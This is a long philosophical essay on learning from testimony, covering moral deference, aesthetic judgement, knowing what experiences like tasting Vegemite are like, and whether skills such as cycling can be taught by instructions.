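A stronger objection is that these people already have the relevant moral standards and need help only in applying them. Susan knows that bullying is wrong, whereas Eleanor acquires a new standard from her friend. Sliwa doubts that there is a sharp line between applying a standard and acquiring one, and some cases do seem hard to classify. Learning that a familiar joke is racist may change a person's idea of racism as well as her opinion of the joke. Still, the distinction makes some difference, since the wedding example would seem much odder if Tom and Sara had asked whether fairness mattered.

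Sliwa offers three explanations for the cases that do seem wrong, none of which involves a special rule about moral testimony. The first is ignorance. Sam is disturbing because he doesn't know that a child's life matters more than a suit, but given his ignorance, phoning a friend is the best thing he can do. Mark, a sexist who asks a friend whether women are as intelligent as men, is disturbing for the same reason, although his question is empirical.

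Not every decent person can answer Eleanor's question, so Sliwa explains Eleanor's case by the controversy over eating meat. Thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about it, and another equally reliable friend might have told Eleanor the opposite. Similarly, if experts disagreed about whether a painting was a real Monet, its owner could not settle the matter by believing whichever expert he happened to ask. Sliwa's remaining explanation is that some people have other motives for asking. Eleanor might be a teenager who wants above all to agree with her friends, or she might want someone to blame if things go wrong.

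The appeal to controversy is partly persuasive, but it implies that Eleanor does not know that eating meat is wrong, even if her friend does. It also makes it unclear why she would do better by thinking for herself, since she would still be taking a side in a dispute that divides careful thinkers. Yet most people think she should at least try. Fileva also sees a gap here, because Sliwa faults both people who ask about obvious moral questions and people who trust an answer to a controversial one. This seems to leave few questions on which deferring is acceptable. The wedding and the bullying may be among them, since they are neither obvious nor publicly disputed. A pessimist can still ask whether they show that deference is acceptable in general or only when one's own judgement is impaired.

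McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues from theories of testimony rather than from examples. She holds that moral testimony passes on warrant, the kind of support that makes a belief a candidate for knowledge, just as other testimony does, and that all the major theories imply this. Eleanor knows her friend's record, which should satisfy reductionists, and non-reductionists require less. An opponent can say that public disagreement about meat gives Eleanor grounds for doubt, but disagreement also gives people grounds for doubt about the Monet. To show that moral testimony is different, he would need a theory on which testimony passes on warrant for claims about trains but not for claims about right and wrong. Unusability pessimists can still accept everything McShane says, since they object to using the knowledge once it is available.

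### The risk of doing wrong

David Enoch's argument in *Moral Deference* applies to using the knowledge too. He argues that, other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If a person can reduce that risk by deferring to someone with better judgement, she sometimes ought to do so.

Susan's case illustrates the argument. It would be wrong for her to stay out of it if her friends are bullying the girl, and wrong to get them into trouble if they are only teasing. Suppose that Susan judges such cases correctly 60 per cent of the time, that her adviser does so 80 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent of each other. Susan then does wrong in 40 per cent of cases if she acts on her own judgement, and in 20 per cent if she follows her adviser.

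The difference comes entirely from the cases in which they disagree. Susan is right and her adviser wrong in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 per cent of all cases, and the reverse is true in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 per cent. So they disagree in 44 per cent of cases, and the adviser is right in 32/44, or about 73 per cent, of those. If Susan follows her own judgement when they disagree, she accepts a 73 per cent chance of doing wrong instead of a 27 per cent chance, and it would be hard to tell the girl that this was the more conscientious choice.

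The calculation assumes that Susan knows how reliable her adviser is, but McGrath's point was that evidence of such reliability is scarce. If Susan had no reason to think the adviser's judgement was better than her own, she would gain nothing by switching. The calculation also assumes that uncertainty about right and wrong can be treated like uncertainty about ordinary facts, which some philosophers dispute. The argument directly concerns what Susan should do, not what she should believe, so she could act on the advice while thinking only that it was probably correct. This last reservation matters less the more reliable the adviser is. If the adviser were right 99 per cent of the time, she would be right in over 98 per cent of their disagreements, and there would be little point in Susan following her advice while refusing to believe it.

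Eleanor's case fits the argument less well. She does nothing wrong by giving up meat, whether or not eating it is wrong. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is wrong, she runs a 40 per cent risk of acting wrongly by eating it and almost none by stopping. Her friend's verdict raises the risk of eating meat but does not change which choice is safer. Enoch's principle therefore implies that, other things being equal, she should stop eating meat before she has asked anyone, and it gives her no reason to defer. The argument is strongest when mistakes are serious and every option might be wrong, as in deciding whether to support a war.

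### Fileva's alternative

Fileva thinks that examples like Susan's refute only an extreme pessimism that no one needs to defend. On her own version, there is a presumption against moral deference, which good reasons can overcome, but no similar presumption against ordinary deference. If two friends are sharing a restaurant bill, one may leave the other to calculate the tip because he can't be bothered. That reason wouldn't entitle him to leave her to work out whether a war is just, since we expect him at least to try.

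Like the optimists, Fileva rejects the usual explanations of this difference. She thinks they all look for a defect in the individual or her belief, when the explanation lies in what members of a moral community expect of one another. At least in the modern West, she argues, people expect every competent adult to help find out what is right, much as citizens should take part in politics. A person can contribute by offering arguments or by saying that a conclusion seems wrong to her. Someone who habitually leaves moral questions to others withholds this contribution. We leave physics to physicists because we do not think that we would find more truths by asking everybody. Fileva accepts that not all societies share the practice she describes, and that traditional and religious ones may expect people to defer much more.

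She also thinks the practice is good, because even a very wise person cannot take account of every point of view. Arithmetic supports her. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 people, this rises to about 98 per cent. If everyone copies one person, it stays at 60. But larger groups do better only if each person is right more often than not. When most people share a prejudice, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, and for long periods most people in many societies saw nothing wrong with slavery.

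Even on Fileva's account, once 101 people have judged independently, each of them would do best to believe the majority, including those who had reached the opposite view. So the arithmetic gives Eleanor a reason to think about meat and to say what she concludes, but not a reason to stick to that conclusion or to avoid believing her friend while she is thinking. She is like Hopkins's chemist, who may believe her colleague and still have a duty to work on the problem. If Fileva is right, Eleanor's fault is that she stopped thinking, which Hills's story mentions, and her belief may be acceptable.

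### Whether beauty and wrongness raise the same problem

People can judge that an act is wrong without perceiving it. "He was wrong to sell the house, though I wasn't there" is an ordinary remark, whereas "The lobster rolls are delicious, but I have never tried them" is puzzling.

Fletcher thinks moral judgements need some acquaintance with their objects, since it would be difficult to judge an act wrong without knowing what it was. But a description can supply all the acquaintance this requires, and Eleanor knows what eating meat involves. He adds that aesthetic deference seems just as odd when a person is already acquainted with the object, for example when someone stands unmoved in front of a painting and believes a critic who calls it beautiful. The requirement that people experience things for themselves therefore does not explain some of the odd cases in aesthetics and nearly all of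 those in morality, so if one explanation covers both, it cannot be a lack of acquaintance.

Understanding is a better candidate. Hopkins has proposed his Requirement, that a believer must grasp the grounds of her belief, for both morality and aesthetics. Eleanor doesn't grasp what makes eating meat wrong, and the unmoved viewer doesn't grasp what makes the painting beautiful. The proposal also explains why first-hand experience seems to matter only in aesthetics. People can usually state the grounds of a moral verdict, while the beauty of a painting depends on details that few descriptions capture. On this view, people normally have to see a painting to find out what is good about it.

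Fletcher has two doubts about explaining both cases by understanding. First, Hills's argument relies on the value of morally worthy action, and nothing comparable seems to be at stake when a person merely believes that a painting is beautiful. Second, he thinks Hopkins's requirement that people grasp the grounds of their moral beliefs nearly repeats what it is supposed to explain, which is why they should not take those beliefs on trust. We still need to know why the requirement does not apply elsewhere. For example, a person who is told that the Spanish word *soñoliento* means "sleepy" may believe it without knowing why it does.

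Fletcher's own answer is that beliefs about beauty and wrongness both concern things that deserve an emotional response, and that bare testimony rarely produces that response. He finds a similar oddity in deferring about one's own good. A patient can trust a doctor about how to become healthier, but it would be strange for him to take the doctor's word that he would be better off giving up some athletic achievement for slightly better health. The theory predicts that deference will seem just as odd about whether something is lovable, shameful or disgusting, and Fletcher thinks it does. The last example is doubtful, because a guest who is warned that a cheese smells disgusting will probably believe it and open a window before smelling anything.

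*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a later paper by Sliwa, makes the comparison with aesthetics closer in one way. Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills's list of abilities cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has been bullied may recognise bullying sooner than someone who has only read about it. But this experience helps them judge new cases without having experienced each one, whereas a filmgoer supposedly has to watch each film to judge it.

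A single explanation of the moral and aesthetic cases would have to show why a person may trust an intuition she cannot justify but not a friend who could justify it, and why trusting the friend still seems odd when the friend is known to be reliable. It would also have to allow Susan to act on her adviser's word, and a museum director to hang a Turner that doesn't move him. The hardest thing to explain may be why the two faults have such different remedies. Eleanor's friend could give her the reasons over dinner, and she might then be able to judge for herself. The editor could talk to Evelyn about *Citizen Kane* for just as long, but most pessimists would still say she had to see the film to judge it.

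## Being told what Vegemite tastes like

The waiter with a cold can learn from the chef that the soup tastes of saffron. But if he has never eaten saffron, can the chef tell him what saffron tastes like? Most philosophers who have discussed such questions say no. Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, quotes the best-known statement of this view, from a 1988 essay by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis says he has never tried Vegemite, the dark, salty Australian spread made from yeast, and so doesn't know what it tastes like. "Unless I taste Vegemite (what, and spoil a good example!), I never will," he adds. He thinks people learn what a new experience is like by having it, and that no lesson, however thorough, can replace this.

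### What a taster gains

On Lewis's view, a person who tries Vegemite for the first time gains abilities and no new information. Afterwards she can remember the taste, recognise it when she meets it again, and imagine it, even in combinations she has never tried, such as Vegemite ice cream. Lewis thinks that knowing what Vegemite tastes like simply is having these abilities. Lessons fail because they give information, and an ability is something else. (People do learn some practical skills partly from instructions, but nobody has written instructions for remembering a taste.)

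Lewis thought that he could know what Vegemite tastes like without having eaten it, if magic or some future brain science put him into the physical state of a person who had. Experience is still the best way to gain the abilities involved and, for now, usually the only practical one.

Cath (2024), in *Knowing what it is like and the three “Rs”*, thinks the ability to imagine that matters is the ability to bring a taste itself back to mind. Someone who has never tried goody gumdrops, a New Zealand ice cream, can imagine that it tastes partly of bubble-gum, but that is not enough. After eating it, she can bring the taste itself back to mind. Imagining a taste badly is not enough either. Cath describes Eric, an American who imagines Vegemite as a sweet spread that tastes of liquorice because his Australian friends enjoy misinforming him.

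### Mary as a case about testimony

In 1982 Frank Jackson described Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the science of colour vision through a black-and-white monitor. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to attack physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. Faulkner treats it as a story about testimony, because Mary got most of her knowledge from other people. If she had heard everything anyone could tell her about seeing red and still did not know what it was like, testimony cannot supply that knowledge.

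Philosophers disagree about what she was missing. Jackson thought it was a fact. Others think she comes to understand facts she already knew through a new concept. They call this a phenomenal concept and think she could acquire it only by seeing red. Lewis thought she was missing abilities. In 2009 Michael Tye argued that she lacked acquaintance with the colour, a kind of direct contact that differs from knowing truths about it.

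Faulkner argues that none of these proposals explains why telling fails. A patient can learn from his doctor that he has arthritis in his ankle, even though he has only a vague idea of what arthritis is and could not interpret the scan. Mary could learn from someone outside that a tomato is a ripe red, even though she lacks that person's concept of red. And Lewis could learn from a friend that Vegemite tastes yeasty, even though he lacks the abilities his friend used to say so.

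This doesn't seem to work as an objection to Lewis. He could accept that Vegemite tastes yeasty, since he claimed that knowing such facts falls short of knowing what Vegemite tastes like. Faulkner's point would be a problem for Lewis only if knowing what Vegemite tastes like were a matter of knowing facts. There is some reason to think that it is, at least in part.

### Why people read books about war

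Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, contrasts the philosophers' pessimism with what people do. Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* for readers who had never been to war, including young people who might enlist and politicians who might send them. Another book collects 148 first-person reports of experiences such as giving birth and being bitten by a shark. If the pessimists are right, these books cannot teach their readers what the experiences are like, despite their titles. L. A. Paul, a leading pessimist, suggests that they teach something else, but says that what they teach is a difficult question.

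The popularity of such books proves little by itself, since people also read horoscopes. Cath gives a better example, the philosopher Nancy Sherman, who has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans about their experiences. In one sense she plainly doesn't know what war is like, but it would be misleading to say that her research has taught her nothing about what it is like.

Cath's solution begins with grammar. "John knows where the best coffee is" means that John knows an answer to the question "Where is the best coffee?", and most theorists analyse "knows when" and "knows why" in the same way. "Sherman knows what it is like to go to war" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows an answer to the question "What is it like to go to war?" Following Daniel Stoljar, Cath takes an answer to be a truth of the form "This is a way it feels to go to war", and people can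 tell one another truths.

Knowing a true answer is not always enough, though. Suppose Miguel shows a friend who has never been to Norwich a photograph of the inside of a café and tells her it serves the best flat white in the city. She knows a true answer to the question of where the best flat white is, but in many conversations we would deny that she knows where to find it, because she couldn't get there using the photograph. Similarly, Mary might look at a brain scan of someone seeing a tomato and think, truly, "That is how it feels to see red." She still wouldn't know what it is like. According to Cath, she knows the right truth but not in the right way, because her knowledge does not rest on any experience of red.

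So testimony can supply an answer without supplying the usual way of knowing it. Cath considers three views about whether it is true to say that a person who has only the answer knows what the experience is like. On the first, it is always false. On the second, it is false in most conversations but true in some, as when a reviewer praises a scholar's deep knowledge of what it is like to go to war. On the third, it is true but misleading, because listeners will assume she has had the experience herself. He doesn't choose between them, since on each view both optimists and pessimists are right about something. Deciding what "knows" means would not settle how much the hearer has learned.

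### Gold, silver and bronze

Cath distinguishes three grades of knowledge about how an experience feels. A person has bronze knowledge if she knows truths about how it feels but does not base her idea of it on any relevant experience of her own. She has silver knowledge if she bases that idea on different but relevantly similar experiences of her own, and gold knowledge if she bases it on having had the experience itself and attended to how it felt.

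Suppose a friend says that Vegemite is very salty and a little bitter, with a yeasty smell, rather like beef stock boiled down to a paste. A hearer born without taste or smell can believe all of this, and even correct other people's mistakes about Vegemite, but his knowledge is only bronze. A hearer who knows salt, yeast and beef stock can reach silver by recalling a stock cube she once licked and the smell of rising dough, and thinking that Vegemite must taste something like this. She gets gold by eating some. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, adds a platinum grade for what she knows while the taste is still in her mouth, since remembering a taste is less vivid than having it.

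The idea behind the silver grade comes from Kendall Walton's work on empathy. In his example, Emily knows that Oscar is exploring a cave. She imagines herself in his place and begins to panic. She uses her own panic as a sample of his, and judges that he feels like *this*. The woman who hears about Vegemite does the same with remembered tastes. The taste of salt comes from her own memory, and her friend tells her which memories to use.

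Knowledge can also vary within a grade. If two people have only read about war, and one has studied soldiers' guilt and shame while the other has also studied their elation and comradeship, the second knows more about what war is like. Cath imagines a similar difference between two people who have tasted Vegemite: Marama, who eats it regularly and can tell it from the similar spread Marmite, and Jane, who tried it a couple of times years ago and can only tell it from something as different as jam.

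The hearer with silver knowledge could probably pass Jane's test. Given a spoonful of jam and a spoonful of Vegemite, she would know which was which, though she had never tasted Vegemite. She would fail Marama's test, since her friend's description fits Marmite just as well. If so, Lewis was too pessimistic about his own example, because words can give a hearer with the right memories part of the ability to recognise Vegemite.

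In his later work Cath treats the medals as a rough guide and puts more weight on how good a person's abilities are. Someone who has often been in a room but cannot form mental images may be worse at imagining it than someone who has only seen a photograph. A single experience may leave a person with poor abilities. The philosopher Andrew Lee describes Ms Scarlet, who looks at a hundred labelled shades of red for five minutes a day and then tries to identify them without the labels. She does badly on the first day but gradually improves. It seems natural to say that she comes to know better what it is like to see scarlet.

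### Building an experience out of old ones

Amy Kind uses the term "imaginative scaffolding" for imagining a new experience by adding to, taking away from and altering past ones. Cath gives an ordinary example. He has never eaten a kiwifruit while walking down Sydney Road, but he has done each separately, so he has a good idea of what doing both at once would be like. His example for war is an ambulance officer who reads Marlantes and notices similarities to her own work with injured, shocked and sometimes violent people.

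Werner (2023), in *Tell me, how does it feel?*, explains why such a reader needs the book. She distinguishes atomic states, which have no parts, such as seeing a shade of red, from complex states, which combine several perceptions, thoughts and feelings. A person may know what each part of a complex state is like and still not know which parts it has. People are poor at predicting how they will react to a new situation and tend to imagine how they should react instead. Another person's account can therefore serve as an "instruction manual" for the reader's imagination. If a soldier writes that he was bored for hours, then terrified, then ashamed of his relief that another man had been hit, a reader who has known boredom, terror, shame and relief can try to imagine that sequence.

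Werner thinks that the reader will usually gain only partial knowledge. How much she gains depends on how many of the parts she knows from her own life, how rich the description is, and how closely she follows it. She also learns only how things were for the writer, and the phrase "what it is like to go to war" covers many people's experiences. A different soldier in the same trench might have felt no shame.

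### Where imagination runs out

A description of a new taste doesn't help someone who hasn't had the simpler experiences that make it up. In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye argue that people can know the simplest qualities, such as the taste of salt or a particular shade of red, only by experiencing them. Someone who learns more about the chemistry of salt knows more about its taste but doesn't know the taste any better. A good Burgundy is different because it has many aspects that a drinker can notice one by one. Cath accepts that, leaving aside magic and future brain science, no one can imagine an atomic experience, one not made up of simpler experiences, without having had it.

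It isn't clear which experiences are atomic. Werner counts tastes among them, but Kind thinks some apparent examples might turn out to have parts when examined closely. Vegemite seems to be a mixed case. A friend can describe the salt, the bitterness and the yeast, but the flavour may include something these words don't cover, and if so the hearer will have to eat some to learn what that is.

A missing sense leaves a much larger gap. Paul describes a blind saxophonist who could gain sight through surgery but cannot build an idea of seeing from sounds and textures. Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, agrees that in such cases the person's own experiences are too distant from the new one. Cath says something similar about psychedelic drugs, which he has never taken. He knows kiwifruit and Sydney Road well, but has little idea how they would seem to him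 on the drug. A learner with no experiences at all would have nothing from which to build an idea of a new one.

Childbirth and grief are harder to classify, because they are complex and most adults know some of the parts. A man who has never given birth has probably been exhausted, frightened and in pain. But Werner suspects that extreme situations produce feelings that ordinary life does not, such as the kind of fear a soldier has on a battlefield. If the pain of labour differs from the pain of a broken leg only in strength and duration, a man who has broken his leg can start from that memory when he tries to imagine labour. If it is a different kind of pain, he has never felt one of the parts of childbirth. He can't work out which is true from his own memories, but a woman who has had both pains could tell him.

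The difficulty with grief is more in how the parts combine. Ole Koksvik points out that a strong mood alters everything else a person experiences, so that even a familiar walk can seem hopeless. Someone who has lost a close friend may know this from experience, and will probably get more from a widow's account than someone who has lost nobody would.

Paul thinks that becoming a parent also belongs on the list. She argues that people without children cannot know what it is like to have one, so they cannot judge how much they would value the experience or rationally decide whether to have a child on that basis. Cath replies that the argument uses "know what it is like" in two senses. Only a parent can have gold knowledge of being a parent, but a rough estimate of its value may require only silver knowledge, which a person might get from looking after younger siblings and talking to parents.

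He supports this with an example about memory. Paul allows that Stephanie, who has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye, can judge whether she would enjoy going again. But Stephanie's memories leave out much of what she saw and felt there. If an imperfect idea built from memories of Skye is good enough for a rough judgement, one built from similar experiences might be too. This shows that an incomplete idea can be useful, but not that a babysitter's idea of parenthood is close enough to be useful. A babysitter has never loved a child of her own, and for many parents that love matters most.

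Someone who has had an experience may later forget what it was like. The philosopher Barbara Montero writes that she can remember that her labour pains hurt but not what they felt like. If she is right, she once had gold knowledge of those pains and now has something closer to bronze. A woman who describes her labour years later may therefore be passing on nearly everything she still knows about how the pain felt.

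### Taking up a speaker's point of view

Faulkner rejects the bronze grade. He thinks knowledge of what an experience is like is knowledge based on facts that are visible only from a subjective point of view, so a hearer who merely believes true sentences does not have it in any grade.

He uses this to explain why Mary cannot learn what red looks like by trusting someone who has seen it. When a physicist tells a layman that E = mc², the layman can know it on her word because she, or her colleagues, could in principle set out grounds that would let him know it for himself. Someone who has seen red cannot do the same for Mary. The speaker can communicate her grounds only by describing them, and the description does not show Mary how red looks from the speaker's point of view. Mary can still treat the speaker's remark as evidence that the tomato is red, as a doctor treats a rash as evidence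 of measles, but this does not tell her what it is like to see red either.

This explanation faces a difficulty, because Faulkner allows a speaker who cannot state her grounds to direct her hearer to them. Someone who has eaten Vegemite can hand a doubter the jar, just as someone who has seen a cat on a mat can tell a doubter to go and look. Faulkner could reply that looking at the cat confirms exactly what the doubter was told, while eating from the jar gives him something that no sentence told him. That seems right, but it returns us to Lewis's point that lessons leave something out, and the condition on trust does little to explain what they leave out.

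Faulkner is more convincing about what speakers hope to achieve. When people describe their experiences, they want their hearers to assume that the description is true and then try to take up the speaker's point of view. Following Richard Moran, he calls this dramatic imagination and contrasts it with merely supposing that something is so. Imagining this way is sometimes easy. If a colleague rolls her eyes during a meeting that you also find dull, you know how it is for her. But it is impossible for Mary, who has no memories of colour. On Faulkner's account, we are optimists when we think hearers can take up the speaker's point of view and pessimists when we think they can't.

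He also holds that a hearer who succeeds has knowledge of the same standard as the speaker's, which is harder to accept. The woman who can tell Vegemite from jam but not from Marmite partly grasps her friend's point of view, but she still knows less about the taste than Marama does. Cath's idea that such knowledge comes in degrees describes her better.

### Novels, headsets and false confidence

Many people would say a novel, rather than a memoir, taught them what some experience was like. But Werner argues that a reader who wants to know what real people felt cannot rely on novelists, even though they often describe feelings better than other people do, because they have other aims. The writer George Saunders has described working on a story about a sexist barber, based on a man from his town. After some weeks he became unhappy with it because a short story needs its character to change,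 though he grants that in real life such men often don't. A reader who studied the barber to find out how the real man felt might instead be learning what the plot required.

Werner also denies that readers learn from a novel how they would feel in the character's situation, since people react so differently. She thinks they can learn what such a situation could be like for someone. That is worth knowing, but someone who has finished a war novel might easily think they have learned more than that.

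This mistake is easy to make because a false idea of an experience can be as vivid as a true one. Eric may imagine his sweet, liquorice-flavoured Vegemite perfectly clearly. In 2017 an Australian charity held an event at which chief executives slept outside to raise money for homeless people, and some wore virtual-reality headsets running a simulation of homelessness. People on Twitter criticised the event as "tone deaf". Cath observes that the executives knew the simulation would soon end and that they could leave it at any time, which homeless people cannot do. Helen Ngo raises a similar worry about simulations of racism. A white user may conclude that the incidents shown are not so bad, because she lacks the past experiences that would let her see what they mean, and so understand less than she did before she put on the headset.

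Erick Ramirez concludes that a simulation can at best show users what an experience would be like for them. Cath thinks this is too strong, since two people's experiences can be alike in some respects without being the same. He gives the example of two LGBTQIA+ students who differ in many ways but still recognise parts of their own lives in each other's accounts of coming out to their families. He also thinks people sometimes have a duty to try to understand someone else's experience. The partner of someone with a serious disability, for example, should try to learn what living with it is like, even though they will learn only part of it. But Cath wants people to make such attempts with humility and to defer to those who have had the experience.

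Plain testimony can help here where vivid imagining cannot. A homeless woman could tell one of the executives that the cold is easier to bear than not knowing when it will end. He may be unable to imagine that uncertainty, but he can believe her and stop relying on the headset to show him what homelessness is like.

### A fact, a way of thinking or an ability

Unavailability pessimism, the view that testimony cannot give the knowledge at all, looks stronger for tastes and pains than for films or moral questions. Evelyn believes that *Citizen Kane* is great, just as the editor does, so the pessimist needs an argument that her belief isn't knowledge. But a person who has only heard Vegemite described will usually say that she doesn't know what it tastes like. Unusability pessimism doesn't apply here, because no one proposes a norm against believing on someone's word that Vegemite is salty.

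Faulkner thinks all three cases have the same explanation, because moral and aesthetic knowledge also depend on a point of view. For morality he uses Hills's example of Ron, an extremist who refrains from killing Tamara only because his rabbi tells him it would be wrong. Faulkner argues that moral knowledge requires the outlook of a virtuous person, including the motives, and that nobody can give Ron that outlook by telling him things. He is right that telling can't provide the outlook, but Ron does seem to know that killing Tamara would be wrong, and what he lacks is decency. Someone who has only heard about Vegemite differs from Ron because she does not know what it tastes like, and her character has nothing to do with it.

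The problem does not seem to be a missing fact either. Grzankowski and Tye imagine a version of Mary who has worn contact lenses since birth that let her see only black and white. She has painted her room in colours that she knows by the labels on the cans, and on her thirtieth birthday the lenses dissolve. If someone had mislabelled the cans, she might look at a green wall and think "So this is red!", and she would not know what it is like to see red. But if a friend then told her that the other wall was the red one, she would know at once, partly from testimony. In the same way, a traveller who ate a strange spread at breakfast can learn what Vegemite tastes like when the cook tells him what it was. Someone who has already tasted the thing can easily learn the fact from another person.

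Grzankowski and Tye doubt that Mary lacks a concept, since they think she could in principle have had any thought before the lenses dissolved. On their view, she needs to base her answer on acquaintance with red. Lewis's example counts against this. Suppose surgeons altered his brain so that he could call the taste of Vegemite to mind, recognise it at the first bite, and know which food it belonged to. It would be odd to insist that he still did not know what it tasted like, although he had never been acquainted with it. Montero's case also counts against their view, since she has been acquainted with labour pain but can no longer call it to mind, and she says that she can't remember what it felt like.

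The hearer therefore seems to lack mainly an ability. Cath's later view combines this with his claim about questions and answers, so that knowing what Vegemite tastes like is knowing a true answer in a way that brings the abilities to imagine and recognise the taste. Lee describes phenomenal concepts as mental representations that make such abilities possible. If he is right, lacking the ability is nearly the same as lacking a way of thinking about the taste.

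On this view, the limit on testimony is real but gives little support to pessimists about beauty. The hearer can be right to trust her friend, her friend can have the authority to tell her, and everything she believes about Vegemite may be knowledge. Her friend's words could also have given her some of the ability if she had eaten the right foods before.

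## Learning to make a stone tool from spoken instructions

A cyclist who begins to fall to the right steers to the right, and the resulting turn tips him back upright. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the rule for this in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). For a given angle of lean, the curvature of the path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The radius of the turn is *v*²/(*g* tan *θ*), where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *θ* is the angle of lean. A rider leaning by 5 degrees needs a turn with a radius of about 29 metres at 5 metres per second, and about 7 metres at half that speed.

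Anyone can learn this rule from a physicist in a few minutes and still fall off. No beginner can measure their lean and work out the right curve in time, and most people who ride well have never heard of the rule. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, adds that a cyclist may have "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how they keep their balance and still be able to ride.

So a learner may fail to pick up a skill from another person's words because she cannot use what she hears, as with the taste of Vegemite, or because the speaker has little to tell her. Someone who has eaten Vegemite can at least report that it is salty, but a good cyclist may describe her own steering wrongly.

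### Whether know-how is knowledge of facts

Know-how is the knowledge a person has in being able to do something skilled, such as dancing the tango or riding a bicycle. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that it differs in kind from knowledge of facts, and this was long the received view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged it in 2001. On their view, called intellectualism, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. They rely partly on grammar, treating "knows how" as knowing the answer to a question, as Cath does with "knows what it is like".

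Intellectualism, the view that know-how is knowledge of facts, seems to imply that people can pass on know-how by telling, since they can usually tell one another the answers to questions. Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, argues that they cannot easily do so, and that intellectualism is therefore false. If Bill knows how Obama will govern and tells Hannah, she then knows too, provided that she understands him and is entitled to believe him. But if Bill knows how to ride a bicycle and tells Hannah how, it does not follow that she knows how to ride one. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard give a similar example, in which a guitarist describes every finger movement in his signature riff to a friend who still cannot play it.

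It is also unclear when learning a skill from someone counts as learning from testimony. In *Testimony and Knowing How*, Hawley (2010) points out that we learn a great deal from talking to people without simply accepting what they say as true. She asks whether there is a useful notion of testimonial know-how. One reason for doubt is that a learner can acquire an ability from someone who is lying to her, if the lie happens to be good advice.

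Peet, in *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, answers this doubt with the example of Sally, a tourist who wants to find a composer's house. A local who knows the city says it is the red house on Bond Street. Sally can find Bond Street, so she now knows how to find the house. In another version, the local has no idea where the composer lived and wants to send her to the wrong place, but the red house he picks happens to be the right one. Sally would still get there, but Peet thinks she does not know how to find the house, because she would succeed only by luck. If Peet is right, some know-how does depend on whether the speaker is reliable.

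This seems right about directions, but someone learning a bodily skill needs to trust her teacher mainly until she can try the advice for herself. Suppose a liar tells a novice to hit a stone close to its edge, thinking this is bad advice, but sharp flakes come off when she does it. After an afternoon of this she surely knows how to make flakes. Her own success has confirmed the advice, so she no longer depends on his word.

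### A recipe, a knot and a swimming stroke

Intellectualists can explain Hannah's failure by saying that she learns the right fact but does not grasp it in the right way. Hawley and Stanley have both suggested a reply of this kind. On this account, a cyclist thinks of a way of riding in a practical manner that guides her movements, which philosophers call a practical mode of presentation. Bill's words give Hannah only a description of that way of riding. Cath made a similar point about Mary and the brain scan.

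The reply works well for recipes. Someone who reads that a salad dressing needs three parts oil to one part vinegar, whisked together, can make it straight away because she already knows how to measure and whisk. If she is following a caramel recipe and has to take the pan off the heat when the sugar is deep amber, she may well burn the first batch, because she knows what amber looks like but not how quickly the colour changes or how much the sugar goes on cooking in the hot pan. The writer could add a warning, but the cook would probably still have to learn the timing by making caramel.

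In an example of Poston's, a fisherman called John asks a friend how to tie the Bimini Twist, a complicated knot, and seems to learn it from the answer. Poston replies that John already had a general skill with knots and gained only the knowledge of how one ought to tie this one, which let him apply his skill to a new case. Peet therefore imagines Bill, who has never tied a knot and hardly knows what one is. Someone he trusts tells him to fold a piece of string over itself, pass the end under the circle and pull tight. If Bill understands each step and can keep them all in mind, he now knows how to tie an overhand knot. Peet thinks that longer instructions fail mainly because people cannot take in so much at once, and that a sufficiently gifted learner might master any knot this way.

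Poston could still say that Bill was using an old skill, since he could already fold string and pull it tight. Peet answers that by this standard hardly anyone ever learns a new skill, because people always build on something they could do before. That is a fair defence of calling Bill's knowledge new. But the case also suggests that words were enough for Bill because he only had to learn a new order for movements he could already make.

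A non-swimmer cannot learn the front crawl this way, because some of the movements are new to her. A coach may tell her to roll her body with each stroke, turn her head to breathe in and breathe out under water. She can believe all of this and even notice other swimmers' mistakes. Peet makes a similar point about a spectator who learns to recognise a triple salchow, a jump in figure skating, without getting any closer to performing one. The intellectualist replies that the non-swimmer has the facts about the stroke but lacks the practical way of thinking about them.

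It is hard to say what this practical way of thinking is, apart from being able to swim. If it is just that ability, the intellectualist has come close to accepting Ryle's view under another name. Glick argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that appealing to such modes does not solve the basic problem that a person can apparently know that something is a way to swim and still not know how to swim.

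Cath's *Intellectualism and Testimony* defends intellectualism without them. Cath thinks Bill never had the knowledge that Hannah needs. Bill knows that a certain way of riding is a way for him to ride in his normal physical state. Hannah would need to know that it is a way for *her* to ride in *her* normal physical state, which is false because she has never practised. Bill can truthfully tell her that she could ride this way after training, but that is a different fact. Cath's account also explains why telling is sometimes enough. If Bill tells Hannah that the way to open a door is to enter 4359 and pull up the handle, she immediately knows how to open it, because she could already press buttons and pull handles.

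This neat explanation has an awkward consequence. Suppose a woman learned to cycle as a child and is now convinced she has lost the skill. Her brother correctly tells her she can still ride. On Cath's account, she seems not to have known how to ride until she believed him, because she did not believe she could. Most people would say she had known all along. An intellectualist might answer that some part of her still held the belief, but it would be hard to find evidence for this apart from her ability to ride.

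The teacher's position is much the same whichever account is correct. Cath agrees that listening to Bill will not give Hannah the physical dispositions she lacks, so intellectualists have no more reason than Ryle to expect riding lessons to work. The contrast between know-how and facts may also be less sharp than Poston suggests. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (2019) argues that both are sometimes easy and sometimes hard to pass on.

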